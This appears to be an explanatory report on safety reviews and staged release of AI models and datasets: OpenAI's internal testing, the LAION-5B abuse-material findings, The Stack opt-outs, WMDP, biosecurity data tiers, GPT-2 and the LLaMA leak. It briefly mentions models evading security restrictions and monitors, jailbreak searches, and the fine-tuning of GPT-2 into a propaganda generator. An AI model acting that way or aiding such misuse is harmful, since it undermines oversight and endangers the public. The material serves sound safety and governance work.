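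During research, OpenAI runs a new model in isolation, without internet access. Before employees can use it for everyday work, the model has to pass tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors can detect it when it doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of real programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI regards the move from research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

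Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes a report on the results. For the most capable models, outside organisations also run tests, and reviewers re-examine the alerts that monitoring raised while staff were using the model. The Safety Advisory Group, which the board committee oversees, may examine the decision at any stage. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

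The staff stage gives reviewers evidence from weeks of real work by people who know what the model is supposed to do, which a test suite can't provide. But the procedure suits a model that stays on OpenAI's computers, because after public release the company relies on the model's training, filters, and investigations of suspicious users. An open-weight model would need a further review in which reviewers assume these protections are absent.

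Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model approved for hosted service needs separate approval before its weights can be released, ChinaTechNews reports. The company says it still intends to publish weights. The new conditions are aimed at its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Since the policy is only days old, no release has yet shown how strictly DeepSeek will apply it.

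Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It reviews whether a model is safe, and then separately whether "the ecosystem", meaning the defenders and researchers who would have to deal with misuse, is ready for it. The company promises in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that helps people find software flaws might fail this review one year and pass the next, once the owners of important software have repaired their systems.

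### Added risk or absolute risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would help attackers more than the models they could already download. For most biology tests the answer was no, because at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well. This comparison assesses marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, whatever else is available.

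The case for comparing a new model's risks with those of models already public is that nobody can recall published weights. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding the new one hardly hinders an attacker, but it deprives everyone else of the benefits, including the chance for independent researchers to study the model.

This reasoning causes trouble when many publishers apply it in turn. Suppose the danger threshold is 20 points above the best downloadable model, and each new release is 3 points better than the last. Every publisher can truthfully call its contribution small, but the seventh release crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method and conclude that publishers should also consider absolute risk.

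The baseline can also change during a review. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. During the review, two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were strong enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance in biology, although its own abilities had not changed. However, OpenAI gave hostile training only to its own model, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

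Publishers also have to decide which existing models to compare a new model against. DeepSeek's policy compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models available through an API. The closed models set a more permissive standard because they are usually more capable. They are also harder to misuse, since the provider can block a request or close an account, so a downloadable model that only equals them could still add considerable risk.

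Marginal reasoning can affect a company's general rules as well as individual releases. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

The marginal comparison is fair evidence for a single release, but as a rule for the whole industry it needs a fixed ceiling. OpenAI had one for gpt-oss in its High threshold, and the model stayed below it. Future open-weight models may not. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. In August OpenAI warned that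 its next major model might reach "Critical", the category above High, in that field. If the gap stays the same, developers of open-weight models could face a similar result in the first half of 2027. No comparable model would be available for download by then, so the marginal comparison would give much the same answer as an absolute one.

### Publishers as judges of their own work

OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, and it also set the threshold, designed many of the tests, trained the hostile versions of the model and decided what the results meant. This arrangement can be worrying even without dishonesty, because a team under pressure can stop looking for a stronger attack once it has a reassuring result. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

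A partial defence is that outsiders couldn't have done the same work. The hostile training relied on OpenAI's private software, its unpublished data and its experience with similar models. An independent laboratory with only the weights might well have produced a weaker attack and found less risk. This is a good reason for the developer to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why the developer should also make the final decision about them.

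Companies can instead bring in outsiders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the usual commitments in such policies. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings. Assessors should be able to see far more this way than they would from a draft paper and a one-hour meeting, though they still work at the company's invitation.

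Publishing the weights also lets anyone repeat the tests and expose a careless review. A developer has some reason to be careful, since exposure would hurt its reputation. But the public learns of any mistakes found this way only after the weights are in circulation.

Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model in September 2026 because of safety concerns, which is some evidence that an internal process can end in a refusal. But the company made that decision itself. An outside body with the power to block a release would answer the objection much more fully than advisers can, but it would need access to the developer's tools and enough expertise to use them.

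### The hub's own checklist

Most people who upload a model have no advisory group, and the nearest thing they have to a procedure is Hugging Face's release checklist. Its stated purpose is to increase a model's "visibility and impact", and most of its advice serves that aim. It advises publishers to choose the right search tags, add a demo and examples that users can copy, link the training datasets, and report the carbon emissions from training if they can. Under the heading "Share Share Share", it tells them to promote the model on social media, since visits and likes move it up the trending list.

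Hugging Face's release checklist includes little about safety beyond advice on gated access, file formats and known limitations. It has no tests for dangerous capabilities or malicious fine-tuning, and it specifies no result that should stop a release. Hugging Face asks for performance figures to show users the model's strengths and weaknesses. The instruction to try the code examples in a clean environment comes after publication, when mistakes in them are easy to correct.

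Some of Hugging Face's advice on organising repositories would also help reviewers. It advises publishers to put each variant of a model in its own repository, label compressed versions, and document how their performance differs. A laboratory that does this is less likely to release an untested version on the strength of the original's approval. The licence, base model and training data fields also record much of what a rights check needs, although publishers fill them in themselves.

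How much checking a small group should add depends on what it has made. If three students train a well-known small model to sort invoices, they have little reason to repeat OpenAI's biology tests, because the base model is already public and their training data has nothing to do with weapons. They should confirm that the base licence allows their release and check their files for customers' invoices. They would also do well to try a few dozen harmful requests on both the original and the new version and compare the answers, since even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals.

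## How does the review of a dataset differ?

If the three students also want to publish the invoices they trained their model on, they have to review the invoices separately, because a model can pass every behaviour test even when nobody has the right to publish its training data. They have to check whether the companies that sent the invoices agreed to publication and whether the files contain names, addresses or bank details.

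A dataset review looks for five kinds of problem that tests of a finished model mostly miss:

- **Missing rights or consent.** A large dataset can contain the work of millions of people under many different licences.
- **Personal data**, such as email addresses, passwords and medical records.
- **Illegal material**, which the reviewers themselves may not be allowed to look at.
- **Hazardous knowledge**, such as data that would help a model design a more infectious virus.
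- **Test answers.** If a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) gets into training data, models can memorise the answers, and their scores no longer measure ability.

### Why a random check misses rare records

Nobody can read a billion records, and a random sample can miss rare harmful ones. If 1 record in 100,000 is harmful, a dataset of a billion records contains about 10,000 harmful ones. Reviewers who check 10,000 records at random still have about a 90% chance (0.99999 to the power of 10,000) of finding none of them. They would have to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

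Random samples work well for finding common faults, such as captions in the wrong language. To find rare ones, reviewers have to compare the records with lists of known bad items or start with the records that software rates as most suspicious.

### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The dataset doesn't contain the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the links. Developers used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

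In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the LAION-5B dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

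Most American institutions may not view such images even to verify them, so Thiel needed a method that didn't involve looking at any. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
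2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the images, checked the matches and sorted out mistakes.
3. LAION-5B came with a numerical summary of what each image shows. Thiel used these summaries to find images similar to the confirmed ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan.
4. He used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that weren't on any list. He also compared the dataset's file hashes with those held by an American child-protection centre.

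LAION later matched 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, about 1 in every 2.6 million links. A random check of 10,000 links would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding one. Thiel's search worked because LAION's own software had given nearly all the matches very high scores, but a search that starts with high-scoring images can miss images the software rated harmless.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before release, mainly with a machine-learning model and a list of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image at that stage with help from a child-safety organisation. According to 404 Media, somebody used Hugging Face in August 2022 to report a caption that seemed to describe child abuse, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and no longer in the dataset.

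### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and described the withdrawal as temporary (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the owner first, and an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner.

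Deleting the bad links and uploading the rest would have created a new danger. Anyone looking for abuse images could have found the deleted addresses in the repository's history. Even without the history, they could have found them by comparing the new version with an old copy.

LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. To clean it, LAION used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a further list from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 matching links together with millions of others, so that a comparison with the old version doesn't reveal which ones led to abuse images. There are two versions:

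| Version | What else LAION removed | Links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Links with a very high explicitness score and suspicious keywords | About 65 million |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Most other sexually explicit images as well | About 176 million |

LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs of links and captions, which is lower than these removals alone would explain. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. Researchers must state their affiliation before downloading either version.

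LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper limit on the number of links to known abuse material, because many of the links were probably dead by then. But LAION compared exact hashes, so it could have missed resized copies of known images and images that weren't on any list. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. Dead links also matter, because a developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have received some that have since disappeared from the web.

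Thiel thought most of the harm came from models already trained on the dataset, and estimated that thousands of models were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had released that model, removed it from Hugging Face only in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). It is hard to tell how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can produce, because a model can also combine what it has learned from legal pictures of children and of adults.

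Stanford could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and Thiel suspects that other companies' private training data has similar problems. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect training data. But LAION could have checked its links against the hash lists first and still published the dataset.

### The Stack and its opt-out process

The Stack, which supplied some of SmolLM2's training text, is a collection of source code from GitHub. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, first published it in October 2022. BigCode chose code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and left out repositories where it found no licence. But many programmers chose those licences before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode built a website, "Am I in The Stack", where repository owners can check for their code and ask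 for its removal.

Few people have used the opt-out. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine people had asked to opt out by the first deadline. They owned 299 repositories. BigCode removed 138 of these, and the licence check had already excluded the other 161. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that for the second version, BigCode removed 22,066 files belonging to 91 users and organisations. A malware scan removed another 59,442 files.

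*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops and interviews with 50 participants. None of the people interviewed wanted to opt out, and most felt neutral or positive about the use of their code. These attitudes may partly explain the low number of opt-outs, but people who attend a workshop on data rights know about the dataset, while many programmers on GitHub probably don't.

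After an author opts out, copies of their code in other people's repositories can also remain in the dataset. Only a repository's owner can withdraw it, so other contributors to a shared project cannot remove their own code. In a forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS operating system objected to the use of their code but had no authority to withdraw the project's repositories. Others replied that the project's licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose.

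BigCode hired 1,399 people to mark personal data, such as names and passwords, in samples of code. It used their work to train a detector, which then masked personal data in the version of the dataset used for training. Hughes and colleagues note that the project couldn't have reliably removed this data after a model had been trained on it.

The third version, from 2026, is less strict about licences. It keeps files in which the software found no licence, although *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that the public has no right to reuse such files. Hugging Face masks personal data in the version meant for training, but also publishes the full 113.7-terabyte collection under the same name without masking. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the full collection may contain passwords and personal data, and leaves users to remove them.

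### The questions WMDP's authors held back

WMDP is a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* so that researchers could measure such knowledge in models and try to remove it. They wrote questions about related topics, such as earlier steps or single components, because a benchmark of the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers.

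Experts were then asked to flag anything sensitive, and each flagged question was immediately dropped. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, where most of the concerns lay. Lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with American export controls on military and sensitive technology.

This process identified 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and the authors kept them as a private test. They compared two models' scores on the private and public questions, before and after further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. That training cut one model's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the training, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute. However,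 outsiders can't see the private questions, so they have to trust the authors' judgement about which ones were too dangerous to publish.

Experts can check 4,157 questions one by one, but not the billions of links in a dataset the size of LAION-5B. There, reviewers can use an automated search to flag records and then check only those individually.

### Keeping test answers out of training data

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can answer half of them. If it memorises the answers to 100, its expected score rises from 50% to 55% even though it hasn't become any more capable. A benchmark's authors therefore try to keep its answers out of training data, usually in one of three ways:

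- They put the files behind a gate or in a password-protected archive. This stops programs that collect web pages automatically, but not a user who later posts the questions elsewhere.
- They add a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it has probably seen a file that contained it. The method fails when somebody copies the questions without the code, or when a developer doesn't look for it.
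- They keep some or all of the test private and run models on it themselves. This gives the best protection, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. If the authors test a model through a company's API, that company also receives the questions.

Publishers of training data have to check it for other people's benchmarks. Searching for the benchmarks' marker strings is easy, but publishers also need to compare the text itself, because copies may lack the marker. Duplicates within a single dataset can also affect testing. Hugging Face's *The Stack* warns users who set aside part of the data for testing that near-copies of the test files may remain in the part they train on.

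### When people already have copies

Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to update their copy when the maintainers announce a new version, and the maintainers can email them about it. People had downloaded the dataset more than 50,000 times by May 2023. The maintainers can't see whether people have deleted their old copies.

They have also been slow to provide updates. BigCode planned a new version every three months, but version 1.2 covered requests up to February 2023 and version 1.3 covers those up to July 2026. A programmer who opted out of the original dataset in March 2023 could have waited more than three years for a cleaned version. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user called arborelia complained of a similar problem with the second version. The user's code was gone from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 and, according to the complaint, BigCode had trained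 a model on it.

LAION's method is more practical for people who want to comply, although LAION can't force anyone to. These users can compare their old copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, without learning which links led to illegal images.

A publisher can keep more control by distributing only references to the data. The second version of The Stack contained file identifiers, and users fetched the files from a separate archive, which could in principle stop supplying a file. The third version includes the files, so users can train on it as soon as they download it, but the archive can no longer withhold a file from them.

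Other publishers have moved to platforms with stronger controls. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, did this for future downloads of Common Voice, its collection of voice recordings donated by volunteers.

### Tiered access to biological data

For the most dangerous data, it may be better not to hand out copies at all. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each:

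| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
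| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains |

BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone. The most sensitive data would go into trusted research environments, where approved scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. English researchers already use such a system for health records, but nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models. Developers who trained a model on high-hazard data there couldn't take its weights out, so the data's classification would also determine whether they could publish the model.

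The case for these controls depends on whether withholding data limits what models can do. OpenAI found little effect when it removed some biology data from gpt-oss, but the evidence is stronger for models trained directly on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This result supports controlling the data, but also shows that anyone who obtains the data can undo the precaution.

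Bloomfield and colleagues limit the proposal to newly created data, since restricting what is already public would achieve little. They would also lift restrictions during a major outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly. They acknowledge that the levels may need revising if models can learn dangerous skills from genetic sequences alone, as some recent work suggests.

*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a set of questions for testing when models refuse biological requests, makes the related proposal that developers remove some biological content from training data and restrict other content to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Systems for verifying researchers exist in neighbouring fields, but as of July 2026 nobody had deployed them systematically for AI and biosecurity. Until someone does, a laboratory that wants to share sensitive virus data has to decide for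 itself whom to trust with it.

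## How does staged release work, and what can it do for downloadable weights?

In a staged release, a publisher that has finished its checks widens access in steps, and it can change or cancel the next step based on what it learns. This is easier with a hosted model than with downloadable weights, because the publisher can return a hosted model to an earlier stage but can't take back a download.

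### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

For language models, the term goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published the smallest first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the process:

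| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

Between releases, four institutions studied the GPT-2 models, including the unpublished ones. They either signed a non-commercial agreement to receive a model or used a secure interface that let them generate text without receiving the weights. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing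 after the model was trained further on a specialised subject.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the three larger models. The average scores, from smallest model to largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the largest model. But Solaiman and colleagues add that the largest model's advantage was greater in its best texts than in its average ones. The difference in averages therefore understates how much a propagandist would gain from the largest model by generating 20 stories and posting the best.

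Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. The November detector reached about 95%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five flagged posts are human-written.

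The Middlebury team showed that misuse was possible. It trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the altered models wrote propaganda for each cause. OpenAI also watched websites and forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, and found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools. Most of the talk had faded by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring can't reveal what a government or a skilled criminal group is doing.

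OpenAI published the full model because it had seen useful applications and little sign of misuse, and because withholding it was becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, but two researchers at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that they could replicate the model.

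By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so the last stage was more useful as a trial of the procedure than as protection against misuse. The earlier stages were more plausibly a safety measure, since OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plans.

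### From smaller models to fewer users

Developers now usually stage a release by limiting who can use the full model, which lets them see how a few selected people use it. If they released smaller versions to the public first, they would see how the public uses a weaker model.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, covers both kinds. Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and then joined Hugging Face, arranges releases by degree of openness: fully closed, staged, hosted on a web page, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and code as well. Developers can put a gate on any of the hosted, API or downloadable forms. In current practice the steps look roughly like this:

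| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees | How it behaves in everyday work | OpenAI's internal deployment stage |
| Vetted testers | Chosen outside experts | Whether specialists can defeat its safeguards | GPT-5.4-Cyber, tested by US and UK government institutes in 2026 |
| Limited API | Selected customers | Faults in real use, and whether safeguards block honest work | GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 |
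| General API | Anyone who signs up or pays | Rarer faults, and misuse by strangers | GPT-5.6 Sol after its preview |
| Gated weights | People who accept terms or win approval | Who obtained access | Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 |
| Open weights | Anyone | What other people choose to report | The largest GPT-2 in November 2019 |

Few models go through all six stages, and most commercial ones stop at the fourth. Hosted demos and previews under a code name can serve as extra stages before a general launch.

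Later stages of a release don't always reach more people. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access also depends on whether people have the resources to run a model, can operate it and find it useful. A free chatbot may have millions of users who couldn't run the same model from its weights. Other people can also widen access without asking the publisher. In May 2019 a programmer named Adam King launched a website where anyone could try the published versions of GPT-2 without writing code.

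OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a limited API stage. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened it to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, which was worried about the model's hacking capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse while still letting honest users work. Defensive security work often looks like an attack at first, so an overly strict filter can block the people it is supposed to help. According to its help pages, OpenAI later opened Sol to several paid plans, while free users get a smaller model.

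Governments may want a say in who gets early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US administration approved Sol's first customers. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government about their participation. It objected to making this the normal procedure because it keeps good tools from defenders and others. An executive order signed that month set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That may be enough time to test a model for hacking skills, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

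A developer can reverse the release of a hosted model, as Anthropic did the same month. It took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

### Trusted-access programmes

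Some developers permanently maintain a restricted tier for uses that would be too risky to open to everyone. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and organisations could apply for a limited partnership, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people who show that they work in cyber defence.

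Members of the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. For example, it can help an analyst search a compiled program for malware without the source code. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the April expansion was meant to take the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Early participants include Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Nvidia, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

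These programmes let a developer match a model's restrictions to its users, so it doesn't have to restrict everyone as tightly as the least trustworthy customer. They also give the developer a good deal of power over who gets the best tools. A large bank can prove that it employs security staff more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program can. OpenAI has set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders, including teams that secure open-source software, but it still chooses the recipients.

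*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests handing such choices to a neutral "staged release board". The board could pick a wider range of early users than the developer would. Testers might also speak more freely, since they wouldn't fear losing access for publishing an unflattering result.

### What a narrow stage can detect

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise correct answer. The chance that the fault never appears in n uses is 0.9999 to the power of n. It therefore has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 uses, and a 99.3% chance in 50,000. If 50 testers each make 20 requests per working day, they reach 5,000 uses in one week and 50,000 in ten weeks.

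A stage without failures doesn't prove that the model has no faults. After 50,000 uses without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that a given fault occurs less than about once in 17,000 uses. If the public then makes a million requests a day, that fault could still appear almost 60 times daily.

These figures hold only if someone notices each failure. A wrong dose looks much like a right one, and if testers recognise only one error in ten, the chance that 50,000 uses will expose the fault falls from 99.3% to 39%. Developers can raise that chance by choosing testers who know the subject and giving them an easy way to report problems.

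The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble later ones. Fifty programmers in one company tend to ask for similar things, so their 50,000 requests may cover far fewer kinds of use than 50,000 independent requests would. If the fault affects only medical questions in Portuguese, they may never find it. Adding a few Brazilian doctors would improve the chance of finding it more than doubling the number of programmers would.

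Neither assumption holds for deliberate misuse. An attacker tries one prompt after another until something works, then repeats it and perhaps shares it with others. A jailbreak that a random user would stumble on once in 10,000 attempts can then succeed almost every time, and the attacker won't report it. A narrow stage also admits people the developer trusts, so a preview with few reported problems is weak evidence of what hostile strangers will do.

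Developers therefore have to look for attacks on purpose. Before and during the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used its own models to search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. OpenAI also had outside experts try to misuse the model in less predictable ways.

### How gated access works

Gated access lets a publisher choose or at least record who downloads its weights. On Hugging Face it works like this:

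1. The publisher turns on access requests in the repository's settings. Visitors can still read the model card, but they can't download the weights.
2. A user logs in, accepts the terms, and agrees to share a username and email address. The publisher can add its own questions, for example about the user's employer, country or plans for the model.
3. With automatic approval, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it.
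4. An approved user downloads the files. The publisher can later withdraw the approval, which prevents further downloads from that account.

Automatic approval gives the publisher a contact list, which is useful for announcing a serious fault or a corrected version. But it keeps out hardly anyone, since a user can open an account with a new email address and make up the other answers. Manual approval can keep people out if the publisher checks applicants' answers, but at five minutes per request, 1,000 requests would take more than 80 hours.

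The terms are an agreement between the publisher and the person who accepts them. If that person passes the files to a friend, the friend hasn't agreed to the terms, and the publisher has no record of the friend. Copyright or other law may still restrict what the friend can do, but the publisher has to find out that the friend has a copy before enforcing those restrictions.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research only, and its staff considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. NTIA cites The Verge's 8 March report of the leak.

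Meta sent takedown requests to websites that distributed the files, but BitTorrent has no central copy to remove. Meta also kept its approval process, so researchers who followed the rules still had to apply for files that anyone could get elsewhere. By 10 March a programmer had published free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

The leak didn't require a technical failure. Weeks earlier, Solaiman had pointed out that gating is unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share things within their circles and the publisher can't watch them do it. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, and they act independently, the chance of a leak is about 5% for a group of 50 and 99.3% for a group of 5,000. A larger group is more likely to find a rare fault, but it is also more likely to leak gated weights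 and end the stage early.

A publisher could try to discourage leaks by giving each recipient a copy with its own watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies that copy. Casper and colleagues describe several such techniques, but it is still difficult to make a watermark that can't easily be noticed or removed. Even a perfect watermark would only identify the source of a leak after it happened.

Solaiman still considers gates worth having because they put some obstacles in the way of sharing. That seems right, since a gate can slow down casual misuse and show the publisher who is interested, but a publisher shouldn't rely on a gate if it couldn't accept a leak. Offering only hosted access gives more protection, though the weights can still leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

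### Do stages help when the last step is final?

A developer that stages weights by size relies on the small models to predict how the large ones will behave. The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. OpenAI found no significant difference between the two largest versions in its tests of bias about gender, race and religion. But the largest was more receptive to a language in a non-Latin script, and detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones. Tests of the smaller models would also miss any ability that appears only in the largest. OpenAI reduced this problem by letting its partners study the full model before release. A developer that stages by users avoids the problem, since everyone tests the model it intends to publish.

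Competitors can make the delay pointless by publishing something similar in the meantime, as happened with GPT-2. A nine-month schedule would be harder to justify today because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. A shorter delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws that the new model can find.

When one developer holds back a model, it can also encourage others to do the same. In 2019 Hugging Face held back a large language model of its own, and so did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far other groups had got in replicating its work. Without that information, a developer can't tell how much its delay will postpone the public release of such a model.

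The most serious difficulty is that the developer can't take the weights back after publishing them. This is also the main reason to release in stages, because if someone finds a fault while the model is still hosted, the developer can fix it before publishing the weights. Offering an API first gives the developer months of real use to learn from. xAI, for example, put Grok 2 in its chatbot in August 2024 and published the weights a year later, after newer models had replaced it.

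An API stage gives useful evidence about weights only if the developer publishes the same checkpoint that people used through the API and tests it without the hosted service's filters and hidden instructions. Even then, ordinary API customers can't retrain the model, whereas people with the weights can.

A fine-tuning API fills part of that gap. Customers send examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them without handing over the weights. Developers normally block harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues argue that a developer preparing to release weights would usually want to allow them and observe the results. Users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. The developer would be helping to make harmful models on its own computers, though it could shut them down. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming may also prefer to wait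 a few months and work unobserved.

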